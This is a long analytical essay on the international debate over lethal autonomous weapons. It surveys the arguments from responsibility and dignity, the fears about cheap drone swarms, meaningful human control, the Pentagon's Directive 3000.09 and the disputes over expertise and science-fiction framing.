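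Five years before *Losing Humanity*, Sparrow (2007) asked in *Killer Robots* whom we should put on trial if a robot committed a war crime. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does this deliberately, not because of a malfunction, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or to frighten other soldiers watching.

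Sparrow considered three possible culprits. The designers built the machine to make its own choices, so the more autonomous it is, the less responsible they are for what it does. The officer who sent it could not control its actions. The machine itself cannot be punished. But Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death. Otherwise, he wrote, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their families never learn who killed them or why. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) calls this the classic statement of the argument.

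Sparrow meant more by "autonomous" than diplomats do now. The robot he described has something like beliefs, desires and values, which it revises with experience. He said that "fire and forget" weapons, which only find their own way to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. So his argument may not apply to a weapon that compares heat signatures with a stored profile, and most of the weapons under discussion in Geneva are closer to this kind.

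Sharkey made a different argument about responsibility, though people often confuse the two. He thought a robot had no agency of any kind, so the problem was that too many humans could be blamed. After a massacre, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each blame the others, or say that someone had tampered with the machine.

The best reply came from lawyers. According to Reason's *Killer Robots: Protectors of Human Rights?*, the legal scholars Peter Margulies and Hollis argued that the law already holds commanders and states responsible for forces under their command, and could do the same when those forces are robots. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors who opposed a ban, added that trials are only one way to enforce the law of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would save civilians. Sharkey disagreed because he thought commanders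 would take less care if nobody could hold them to account.

For today's weapons, the lawyers seem to be right. An officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will hit has made a choice, and a court can judge whether that choice was reckless. Sparrow's worry that this punishes her for things she could not control has more force if the machine really makes its own decisions. In either case, a state could meet much of the objection by deciding in advance who will be liable, a step well short of a ban.

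### Dignity

Peter Asaro argued that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged, in that particular case, that the force is legal and moral. He derived this duty from the rights to life and to due process. Those rights have exceptions, but he thought someone has to consider whether an exception applies, and an automatic process cannot do so. His argument did not depend on finding someone to blame, and it implies that the duty also binds police, border guards and prison staff.

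Others made similar claims in terms of dignity. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur, called using unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity". Asaro thought that existing law already implied the duty he described. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a writer for ICRAC, the group he co-founded, was more modest about a related idea, that a human being must answer for every decision to use violence in war. The writer says, "We declared a new principle," and adds that nobody had claimed to prove it from law, philosophy or science.

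Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to put the argument from human dignity first. Objecting only that machines might hit civilians seems to imply that machines may kill soldiers, which Rosert and Sauer reject because soldiers have dignity too. Their other reason was tactical. Better software would not remove the objection that it is wrong for a machine to reduce a person to a data point and kill him. They found that campaigners and diplomats had neglected the dignity argument. Of the ten guiding principles from the Geneva talks in August 2018, five were legal and none mentioned dignity.

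Rosert and Sauer also answered the objection that dignity is vague, replying that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague as well, and the law of war depends on both. Another objection was that the victim is dead whether a human or a machine killed him. They replied that the difference matters to the person dying and even more to the society that kills him, which may lose touch with its own moral norms if none of its members has to bear the burden of killing. Others had pointed out that dignity carries little weight in the CCW, which is concerned with the law of war, but Rosert and Sauer thought the talks might well move elsewhere.

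They say it is wrong to delegate the decision to kill, however well the weapon tells soldiers from civilians. They do not spell out that if Arkin turned out to be right, and robots killed fewer civilians than human soldiers did, a campaigner who followed their advice would still have to call for a ban and explain it to the families of the additional civilians killed. Some people will accept that, as they accept that a state shouldn't torture even when it would work, but others won't, and no experiment will settle the disagreement.

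The argument also needs to explain what is special about robots, since a soldier who dies in an artillery barrage was not the subject of anyone's careful thought either. Sparrow took up this sort of difficulty in a later paper, *Robots and respect*. He granted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in some restricted settings, was stronger than critics had acknowledged. He still thought such targeting failed to respect the humanity of the enemy, but said that the strongest form of this argument works only if we see the robot itself as doing the killing. Sharkey, who was on the same side, had insisted through much of his 2012 paper that a robot is no more a moral agent than a refrigerator.

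More recent writers have tried to avoid this difficulty. *Crimes of dispassion*, a reply to the claim that machines could be more humane, considers the people who use the weapons as well as those who die. It argues that killing through a system becomes routine and that users feel authorised to do it, which erodes their moral restraint. This is a claim about human behaviour, so evidence could bear on it whether or not a robot does the killing. Human Rights Watch has also come to argue from dignity. One of its later texts uses the same phrase about data points and adds that programmers' biases may affect whom the weapon selects.

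### Cheap weapons in large numbers

Russell thought arguments from morality and honour would not move the governments that mattered, especially because each distrusted the others' morality and honour. So when he spoke in Geneva in 2015, he appealed to their self-interest.

He argued in Issues in Science and Technology that a weapon without a human operator can be very small. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. Factories could eventually make these weapons very cheaply, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. Since nobody has to supervise each one, whoever owns the container can release them all at once. He concluded that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction that anyone could use on any scale. Their owner could kill every male between 12 and 60 in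 a city, or every member of a religious group, and leave the buildings standing. A war could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line like the use of a nuclear weapon.

Russell called the scenario speculative, and later helped make the film *Slaughterbots* to show people what he meant. He also had a precedent in biological weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap means of mass extermination. President Nixon became convinced that such weapons would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969. Russell hoped the United States would see that it had already accepted the same argument.

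This reverses the toy-gun argument, because Russell feared a machine that could tell people apart and Human Rights Watch feared one that could not. Both fears can be justified, because a program might sort people by apparent age and sex and still not recognize that a man is surrendering. But it is awkward for one campaign to make both arguments, since greater accuracy weakens Human Rights Watch's and strengthens Russell's. The low error rate Arkin had in mind would not protect civilians from an army that wants to kill them.

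The most serious reply is that the argument covers only some of the weapons. A tank or submarine that picks its own targets may be a bad idea, but it is too large to be shipped by the million in a container. Russell recognized this. In late 2019 he joined a small meeting of advocates and opponents of the weapons at Max Tegmark's house, where they discussed a treaty setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. It would ban small anti-personnel drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. They had in mind the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought such a treaty would be better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit and a black market to appear. He also disliked that states would in effect be accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

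So campaigners had two conflicting pieces of advice, with little evidence for either. Rosert and Sauer cited polls in which 55 per cent of Americans and 71 per cent of Germans opposed such weapons or the use of AI to control them. Those polls show public opposition, but not which argument would persuade a defence ministry. Russell's appeal to self-interest had not won over the Americans or the British.

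### Meaningful human control

People who disagreed about what was wrong with autonomous weapons could still agree that a human should stay in charge, which helps to explain why Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" became so popular. Those worried about civilians wanted a person there to use judgement, those worried about responsibility wanted a person to blame, and those worried about dignity wanted a person to make the decision. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) gives both legal and ethical reasons for keeping humans in control.

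The word "meaningful" is in the phrase "meaningful human control" because a human can be present without controlling much. Human Rights Watch distinguished weapons that need a human command to fire from those that a human can only override, and counted the second kind as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited. It gave the example of the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx gun that American forces used in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. According to the military writer Peter Singer, the operator has half a second to overrule the machine, and few people are willing to do so. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine despite contrary evidence "automation bias".

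It remains unclear how much time and information a person needs for her control to be meaningful. In their 2020 paper, Rosert and Sauer recommended the concept even though they called it "quite fuzzy" and noted that it was not yet binding law. Since engineers can make almost any weapon autonomous, it is hard to write a ban that covers the right objects and no others. A treaty could instead require people to keep control, whatever the weapon looks like. The Campaign had begun to move the same way. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* describes a shift from calling for a ban to requesting meaningful human control, though not a radical one, because some of the older moral arguments already implied a strict version of such control. The open letter that Russell helped to launch in 2015 also asked for a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

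Sparrow had doubted in 2007 that such a rule would last. He thought the reasons for building military robots were also reasons for letting them decide when to fire, and that human operators would become a disadvantage as battles sped up. An army that kept to the rule would fight more slowly, and would need to trust its enemies to keep to it too. But the rule would stop the attack that Russell feared, because a swarm would no longer be cheap to operate. If one person could properly check the targets of ten drones at a time, an army would need 100,000 people to release a million drones.

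## Who counted as an expert

Military lawyers were the first to challenge the campaigners' expertise in detail. In February 2013, three months after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, Michael Schmitt, chair of the international law department at the US Naval War College, responded with *A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He called Human Rights Watch's reports "deservedly influential" and said he usually agreed with the organisation on key issues, but he thought much of *Losing Humanity* was wrong about either the facts or the law. A few months later he and his colleague Lieutenant Colonel Jeffrey Thurnher expanded the article into *Out of the Loop* (2013), which also concluded that a ban made no sense as law, policy or military practice.

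### The military lawyers' reply

Schmitt's main correction was that Human Rights Watch had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a prisoner with it, while a biological weapon is unlawful even if an army releases it only on enemy troops. A weapon is unlawful for being indiscriminate only if, given its intended use, an army could never aim it at a lawful target. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were very inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert. It broke the law by firing them towards cities. By the same reasoning, a robot that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier would be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert, or against warships far from any shipping lane.

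Schmitt was right about the law, and *Losing Humanity* had overstated its case. But the same rule prohibits the weapon that worried Human Rights Watch most. Schmitt accepted that an anti-personnel robot designed for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell fighters from civilians. He also accepted that the law's standard for doubt would be hard to turn into software, because it depends on when a reasonable attacker would hesitate.

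Campaigners at Human Rights Watch set out 12 arguments for a ban in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) and rebutted 16 contentions from critics in Human Rights Watch (2016). To the argument that the weapons could be used lawfully in the desert or on the high seas, they replied that armies that owned the weapons would not keep them there. This is a prediction about how armies behave, so lawyers have no special authority on it. Schmitt's own example tends to support the prediction, since Iraq had a missile it could lawfully use in the desert and fired it at cities.

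Schmitt and Thurnher were also right that the law may not demand more of a robot than of a weapon with a human operator. Human Rights Watch had worried that fighters could trick a robot by hiding their weapons, but fighters have pretended to be civilians for centuries, and that doesn't make rifles unlawful. Schmitt added that pilots routinely fire at aircraft too far away to see, so they cannot be reading anyone's emotions. Seeing the target doesn't always help either. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close to a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. These cases show that a human in the loop can make terrible mistakes, but not that a machine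 would have recognised the helicopters.

The lawyers' arguments about technology were weaker. They accused Human Rights Watch of speculating, and said that a ban was premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. But the Pentagon definition they went on to quote covers the Patriot and Aegis missile defences, which American forces had operated for years. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that picks out radars by itself, was also in service. The lawyers then made forecasts of their own, including that future weapons would have general artificial intelligence with human-like cognitive abilities.

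Some of their evidence was also hard for outsiders to check. They cited an undated set of Pentagon talking points, "on file with author", for the claim that the Pentagon had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons beyond supervised local defences, and an interview at a naval laboratory for the claim that robots would not act on their own. Such citations are ordinary in law journals, and the claims may well have been true. But readers had to trust the authors, who had access to this evidence because they worked for the military.

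Schmitt also appealed to experience more directly, writing that anyone who believed a man in the loop was a cure-all had "not experienced the fog of war". Human Rights Watch hadn't called it a cure-all, and the organisation had more experience of war than his remark implies. Marc Garlasco, one of the three people who had answered Schmitt on its behalf about Iraq ten years earlier, had previously helped choose targets at the Pentagon.

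Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made a similar case from the universities, though their careers also show how people moved between the sides. Waxman had worked on detainee policy at the Pentagon, and Anderson had once directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, which Steve Goose was running when it published *Losing Humanity*. With Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, they wrote *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict*, on how rules for the weapons should develop. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that governments should judge each weapon case by case under existing law. The campaigners disagreed, and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, which co-wrote *Losing Humanity*, titled its 2013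 memorandum to diplomats "The Need for New Law".

A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy contrasted the two sides' reasons for reviewing weapons. The Pentagon reviews them so that people keep an "appropriate" degree of control as automation gradually increases. Human Rights Watch wanted reviews to identify, as early as possible, any technology that could lead to a fully autonomous weapon, so that a treaty could stop its development. Both sides wanted lawyers to examine weapons early, but legal expertise could not settle which purpose was better.

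The dispute has gone on for more than a decade, and it no longer involves only military lawyers. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), defended himself against Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who had called him too optimistic about technology. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) repeats Schmitt's complaint that critics misunderstand the law, and adds that they define the weapons too broadly. The critics took much of their definition from the Pentagon.

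### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the directive was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. It can't have been a response to *Losing Humanity*, because departments don't write such documents in two days. Paul Scharre's working group had been dealing with the same problem inside the government.

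The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing, and switch its functions on and off. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions. Designers must protect it against tampering, and the armed services must train operators and keep the training up to date.

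Some weapons can then go through the normal process. These include semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defences of ships and bases, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Senior officials must approve anything more ambitious before development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. The department can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

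Commentators disagreed about whether the directive was a ban. Human Rights Watch (2013) told the public that it required a human "in-the-loop" for the time being, and Steve Goose took it as a sign that the United States shared his concerns. The International Human Rights Clinic told diplomats that it generally prohibited the use of autonomous weapons for five to ten years, with loopholes. But ICRAC's *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, an introduction to a December 2012 article, says the directive gave "clearance" for their development.

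The directive prohibited no weapon outright, so ICRAC was closer to right, though "clearance" goes too far because officials would still have had to approve each weapon. The five to ten years seem to come from the department's deadline to renew the directive or let it lapse. The department reissued it in January 2023. As the International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, the new version still binds only the Defense Department. It doesn't apply to the CIA, and the United States has no government-wide policy that would cover police or border guards.

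The directive's definition has probably mattered more than its rules. Duck of Minerva explained that in 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by how far humans choose the targets, while the Pentagon seemed to sort them by how far humans can intervene. Human Rights Watch also included weapons with very limited supervision, so someone had to judge how limited it was. The Pentagon's test was easier to apply, and the Campaign and the ICRC eventually adopted much the same wording.

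The definition helped both the people who wrote it and their opponents. The words "once activated" put a human decision at the start of every attack, which suits lawyers who argue that somebody is always responsible. The definition also covers missile defences that almost nobody wants to give up, so opponents who use it must keep explaining which weapons they don't mean. But when campaigners in Geneva described an autonomous weapon, American delegates could hardly accuse them of inventing the category.

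The Pentagon's leaders didn't always describe the policy accurately. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, said in October 2016 that there would "always be a man in the loop", in a remark reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the directive doesn't promise that. Schmitt and Thurnher, who had read it closely, expected the United States to stop keeping a person in the loop. They reasoned that it takes scores of people to operate one remotely piloted aircraft, that an enemy can jam the link to it, and that battles may become too fast for human operators. For the last point they quoted Noel Sharkey, who had made the same prediction as a warning.

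### The researchers' letter and the founders' letter

Russell and other AI researchers who wanted a treaty could speak with more authority than the lawyers about what software would soon do. On 28 July 2015 they released an open letter at the field's main international conference, in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute hosted it and verified the signatures. The signatories wrote that armies could deploy autonomous weapons within years, not decades, and that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. The four-paragraph letter barely mentioned the law of war. It also said that most AI researchers had no interest in building AI weapons and didn't want others to tarnish the field by doing so.

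The 4,667 AI researchers who signed included, by Russell's account, almost all the leaders of the field. Reporters paid more attention to some of the nearly 27,000 other signatories. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* described the signatories as led by Stephen Hawking and by Elon Musk, whom it called a "noted AI doomsayer". Neither was an AI researcher. *Out of the Loop* (Brown, 2016), a law article with the same title as Schmitt and Thurnher's, likewise named Musk, Hawking and Steve Wozniak and then referred to "these researchers". It also reported that they feared the weapons' AI might become too complex for people to control, which the letter does not say. Hawking and Musk had said similar things about AI in general, and Brown may have read that better-known worry into the letter.

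So the famous names got the letter noticed but made it harder to see whose technical judgement it expressed. Former soldiers weren't necessarily impressed by the researchers. Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) said that he, Russell and Toby Walsh had written a reply, and thanked Wallace for arguing in public.

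In August 2017, the heads of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies released another letter at the same conference in Melbourne. A budget shortfall had forced the UN to cancel a meeting on the weapons, and the letter urged governments to prevent an arms race. Musk signed it too, as did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The signatories presented themselves as people whose products others might turn into weapons. That gave them a reason to speak, but most of them didn't sell arms, so a treaty would probably have cost them little.

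### Other researchers disagreed

*On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018) was the most careful technical criticism of the 2015 letter. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Catherine Tessier worked at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and Thomas Powers was a philosopher at the University of Delaware. They said they shared the signatories' unease but thought the science did not support the letter.

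Critics argued that the letter shortened the Pentagon's definition, leaving out the part about supervised weapons, and then used "autonomous weapon" and "AI weapon" interchangeably. They doubted its claim that such weapons would be ideal for ethnic cleansing, since people who commit such crimes may not care much about precision. They also saw a contradiction in its forecast that weapons only major powers could afford to develop would soon become as cheap as Kalashnikovs.

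The letter's critics had a stronger argument from history. The letter compared AI researchers with chemists and biologists who don't want to build weapons, but French and German chemists had developed poison gas during the First World War, and many great physicists worked on nuclear weapons. The critics thought public horror after the war, not the scientists, had led to the bans on gas.

Some of their other points were weaker, despite their expertise in AI. An expensive technology can become cheap once other people copy it, and Ganascia and colleagues allowed that this could happen with software. They said it would be impossible to build a training set that could teach a machine to recognise, among other things, a particular person's face, a uniform or someone carrying a gun, but companies were already selling face recognition in 2018. They also misread a directive, wrongly saying that the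 Pentagon had decided on a ten-year moratorium, and so treated the call for a ban as somewhat irrelevant.

Ganascia and colleagues' last objection was about who was speaking. The letter was titled "An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers" and did not distinguish its authors from the people who merely signed it. Ganascia and colleagues thought that scientists who speak for their whole community should first debate the matter within it and be sure that their knowledge supports what they say, or the public might stop trusting them.

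Surveys are a better guide to what the community thinks than signature counts, because nobody knows how many researchers read the letter and decided not to sign. Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military work, particularly software for logistics. This supports the letter's claim that most AI researchers don't want to build such weapons. However, fewer than one in five of those invited responded, and they may have been the ones who cared most.

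Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed a different group, 160 AI professionals in the United States, and found that most felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. This is compatible with the earlier survey's result, since someone can be happy to write software that predicts when a truck will break down and still refuse to help a drone choose whom to kill. The two surveys show that the people who wrote the letter were not a fringe group, but they don't show whether the weapons would be unlawful or how soon they would work.

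### Insiders who wanted restraint

Campaigners particularly valued support from people who had something to lose by giving it. Russell cites Roger Carr of BAE Systems, who spoke against letting machines decide to kill, and General Paul Selva, who did the same in testimony to Congress.

Carr and Selva both had more to do with weapons than most of the 2017 founders, so their statements carry more weight, but campaigners sometimes make too much of them. BAE was then leading the development of Taranis, a British drone designed to fly by itself. Schmitt and Thurnher noted that it would not attack without a human operator's approval, and that the British government had no plans for fully autonomous weapons. Carr was therefore promising not to build something that the government, BAE's main customer at home, hadn't asked for. Selva was answering a question about the Pentagon's directive, and he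 defended the department's own restraint. He wasn't asking for a treaty, which would have bound the United States more firmly than a policy it can rewrite.

James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded all NATO forces in Europe, told an interviewer in 2016 that it would be very dangerous to give an autonomous vehicle a geographic area and tell it to kill anything that moved there. He thought this would violate the laws of war. Schmitt, a leading military lawyer, would probably have agreed, at least where civilians might be present, but he had written in 2013 that no country was even contemplating such a weapon. Stavridis thought the possibility arose whenever an army took the human out of the loop. The two men disagreed about what armies were likely to do, much as Schmitt and Human Rights Watch had.

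### Did campaigning cost the experts their authority?

In *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek, who study security at Charles University in Prague, argue that the Campaign hurt itself by recruiting so many experts. They say the line between researchers and activists blurred, as scientists lent their reputations to a political cause and emphasised some facts over others, while campaigning organisations published their own research. They think this "hybridization", as they call it, eroded the special authority of science and produced an inconsistent account of the threat that governments could easily dismiss. They don't oppose a ban, but they suggest that a more modest debate among experts, aimed at whatever all sides can accept, might achieve more.

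Public descriptions of autonomous weapons were inconsistent. Amnesty International defined killer robots as weapons that attack people, while other organisations used definitions broad enough to include weapons that attack only missiles. Some campaigners said the weapons didn't exist yet, and others said they already did. The ICRC said they need not use AI, while a BBC report described them as weapons controlled by AI. In a letter, 90 health professionals warned that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. Doctors know a great deal about wounds, but the warning also depends on the future price of drones, which they are no better able to predict than anyone else.

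Solovyeva and Hynek's method can't show that the experts' behaviour caused the Campaign to fail. They used discourse analysis, collecting statements, looking for common themes and contradictions, and interpreting what they found. They say their texts are only a selection. Such a study can establish that campaigners contradicted one another. To show that this prevented a treaty, the researchers would need evidence that governments discounted the experts for campaigning, such as interviews with delegates or a comparison with a similar campaign whose experts had stayed neutral. They acknowledge that many other arms campaigns also involved a wide range of people, and answer that autonomous weapons are unusually hard to define. That is true, but this difficulty might by itself explain the lack of a treaty.

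Some of the contradictions are also less serious than they look. Solovyeva and Hynek contrast a 2018 Guardian article, which said the weapons didn't exist, with a 2022 campaign website, which said they did. Between those dates, UN investigators reported on the Kargu-2 drones in Libya. Whether or not that report was right, people who changed their minds after reading it weren't being inconsistent.

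Their best evidence is what governments said. Russia complained in 2017 that there were no working samples of the weapons to discuss, and China said in 2018 that the weapons still lacked a clear and agreed definition. Both were responding to real weaknesses in the debate. But Russia then proposed a definition covering only weapons that operate "without any participation of an operator", which would exclude nearly everything anyone was building. A clearer definition from the Campaign would not have stopped Russia from preferring a narrower one.

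Solovyeva and Hynek also apply their standard mostly to one side. If taking part in advocacy makes experts "unavoidably biased," readers should worry about Schmitt's bias too. He wrote that his views were his own and not the Pentagon's, but he was on its payroll and arguing against a treaty it didn't want. His point about the Scuds was still correct, and Russell's campaigning doesn't make him wrong about quadcopters.

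The order of events in Russell's case doesn't fit their theory well. By his account in Issues in Science and Technology, the British and Americans disliked his message in Geneva before the open letter made him one of the best-known campaigners.

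## The charge that the danger was science fiction

The writer Joshua Foust, who opposed a ban, thought people worried about autonomous weapons partly because American films and television series such as *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Battlestar Galactica* had taught them that machines working without human input would be "the downfall of humanity". Carpenter quoted the passage on Duck of Minerva in August 2013. Earlier that year Gregory McNeal, a law professor who also opposed a ban, had written in Forbes that Human Rights Watch relied on scare tactics and that the "killer robots meme" was central to them.

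A film image helps listeners who know nothing about infrared target profiles picture the danger, but it also makes the warning easier to dismiss, because they know the film is fiction. The person giving the warning then has to deny things she never claimed. In the Terminator films, a military computer network called Skynet turns on the people who built it. Human Rights Watch feared that a robot would follow its orders and still mistake a child with a toy gun for a fighter, and Russell feared that its owners would order a massacre. Neither fear involves a rebellion, yet Mary Wareham told Carpenter that the Campaign had used its first press release to deny that it was talking about the Terminator, and was still repeating the denial more than a year later.

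The 2015 open letter was also treated as science fiction. One science website reported it under the headline "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over". Karlin Lillington's Irish Times article *A very serious issue lies behind the ‘killer robots’ mockery* pointed out that the letter warns that people and nations will use the weapons for bad ends, not that robots will take over. Human Rights Watch (2018) described a public event at which a humanoid show robot called Sophia invited the Campaign's coordinator to the stage with the words "Please let me assure you that I am not a killer robot." Human Rights Watch had to explain that the Campaign had never made any claim about Sophia.

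Even if Foust was right about where the fear came from, the weapons could still be dangerous. Many people first heard of asteroid impacts from films, and that danger is real. Carpenter instead answered him by listing film robots that audiences like, including R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and the reprogrammed Terminator that protects a boy in the second film. Readers of the blog reasonably objected that most of her examples want to be human, or are good mainly because they fight bad robots. Audiences like these robots because the scriptwriters gave them something like a conscience, which campaigners said a real weapon would lack.

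### The Terminator in Geneva

Delegates from 87 countries attended the first CCW expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and heard from seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists. Carpenter collected the press coverage for Good Authority. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used a similar headline with a picture from *The Terminator*, and a few outlets used Cylons, the robots from *Battlestar Galactica*. That August, when the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, said that states should outlaw the weapons, a stock photo of Terminators accompanied the news.

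By Carpenter's account, no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator from the floor of the meeting. Only supporters of the weapons brought up science fiction, and they did it to portray the campaigners' case as hype. Arkin said that the coalition's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view that would not demonise the weapons. Carpenter took this as a veiled jab at the campaigners.

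She was present, but she sympathised with the Campaign, and "supporters" describes these two men only loosely. Arkin had written that he hoped nobody would ever need such robots. Melzer had been a legal adviser to the ICRC, and his slide might have been a joke about the newspapers.

The campaigners were also less strict about avoiding science fiction than Carpenter suggested. She wrote that, apart from its name, the Campaign had generally avoided science-fiction metaphors, and that editors had usually chosen the Hollywood headlines on its allies' articles. But the bibliography of her own later article, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, lists two pieces that Wareham wrote in 2014. The Campaign's website carried "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and Human Rights Watch posted "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" the week before the Geneva meeting. Three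 years later the Future of Life Institute, an ally outside the coalition, brought *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film whose villains were people, to Geneva.

### Dahm's column and its headline

Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, had led a large study in 2010 of the technology the Air Force would need in the coming decades. On 15 February 2012 he published a column in the Wall Street Journal headlined "Killer Drones Are Science Fiction". Anyone who read only the headline would have concluded that a senior insider thought there was nothing to discuss.

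Dahm's argument was different. Arizona State University, where he directed a defence research programme, summarised the column in *Advances in robotic weapons systems give rise to complex issues* (2012). According to that summary, he thought the best option was to keep people involved in the critical decisions when armies use autonomous systems, and he gave reasons for doing so even from a strictly technological point of view. His advice assumes that the Air Force could remove people from those decisions and would have to choose whether to do so. Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, so Dahm may not have chosen his.

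He was not an ally of the campaigners, however. His conclusion did not depend on a treaty, and a technological reason for keeping a human in the loop may disappear when the technology improves. But although the headline placed them on opposite sides, he and Noel Sharkey were fairly close on what armies should do in 2012.

Dahm's column appeared almost three weeks before Article 36 called for a ban and nine months before *Losing Humanity*, so its headline could not have been a reaction to the Campaign's publicity. "Science fiction" was already the natural way to dismiss the danger before the Campaign existed.

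### Why campaigners took the name "killer robots"

The phrase "killer robots" predates the Campaign. Sparrow used it as the title of his 2007 paper. Human Rights Watch, which had once turned ICRAC away, put it in the subtitle of *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, even though its Hollywood associations had worried campaigners. The coalition then used the phrase in its name.

Marc Garlasco explained the choice of name to Carpenter with a lesson from Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought that if a speaker never mentions science fiction, the audience keeps thinking about it, but if she mentions it once and moves on to real weapons, they can listen to the rest. Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that her conversations with campaigners suggested the name was always more about getting the media interested, and she thought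 this had worked. Rose Eveleth, in The Atlantic, called the name the smartest thing the movement had done, but added that nobody had defined it well.

The Campaign tried to keep the benefits of the name without its associations. Its logo showed gears and crosshairs, and Wareham liked to say that campaigners loved robots and just didn't want anyone to arm them. Campaigners used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it, but wrote about "fully autonomous weapons", distinction and proportionality in papers for governments and military lawyers.

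Rosert and Sauer argue that the name "killer robots" suggests a threat to human existence and appeals to reporters, but also makes the subject sound like science fiction and encourages the idea that the weapons do not exist yet. Opponents of a ban could then describe the talks in Geneva as premature speculation. Rosert and Sauer thought this could stall the CCW, as it had when experts still regarded blinding lasers as weapons of the future. In their view, the subject began to seem less futuristic once diplomats started to ask how people and machines should share the work of choosing targets.

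Films also give people a misleading idea of what counts as an autonomous weapon. Someone who expects an armed metal skeleton won't recognise a Harpy, which looks like a small aircraft and was in service before the Campaign existed. To that person, killer robots would still seem to belong to the future however many autonomous weapons armies bought.

Lillington also worried that the name would fix the issue in people's minds as a "silly season" topic, or might even make some of them look forward to a war that resembled their favourite games.

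Both verdicts can be right, because Garlasco was talking about getting a hearing, while Rosert and Sauer were talking about the negotiations that followed. In 2013 the coalition was unknown and needed newspaper coverage, which the name helped it get. Later its representatives had to persuade diplomats that the weapons were an urgent problem, and the name Campaign to Stop Killer Robots could work against them however carefully they chose their words.

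### What the surveys found

Human Rights Watch had a legal reason to care what the public thought. The Martens clause, part of the Hague Conventions on the law of war, says that in cases treaties do not cover, people remain under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". *Losing Humanity* argued that many people were shocked by the idea of machines deciding to kill, and that governments should take this into account. That shock would be a weaker basis for new law if it came only from a frightening name or a film.

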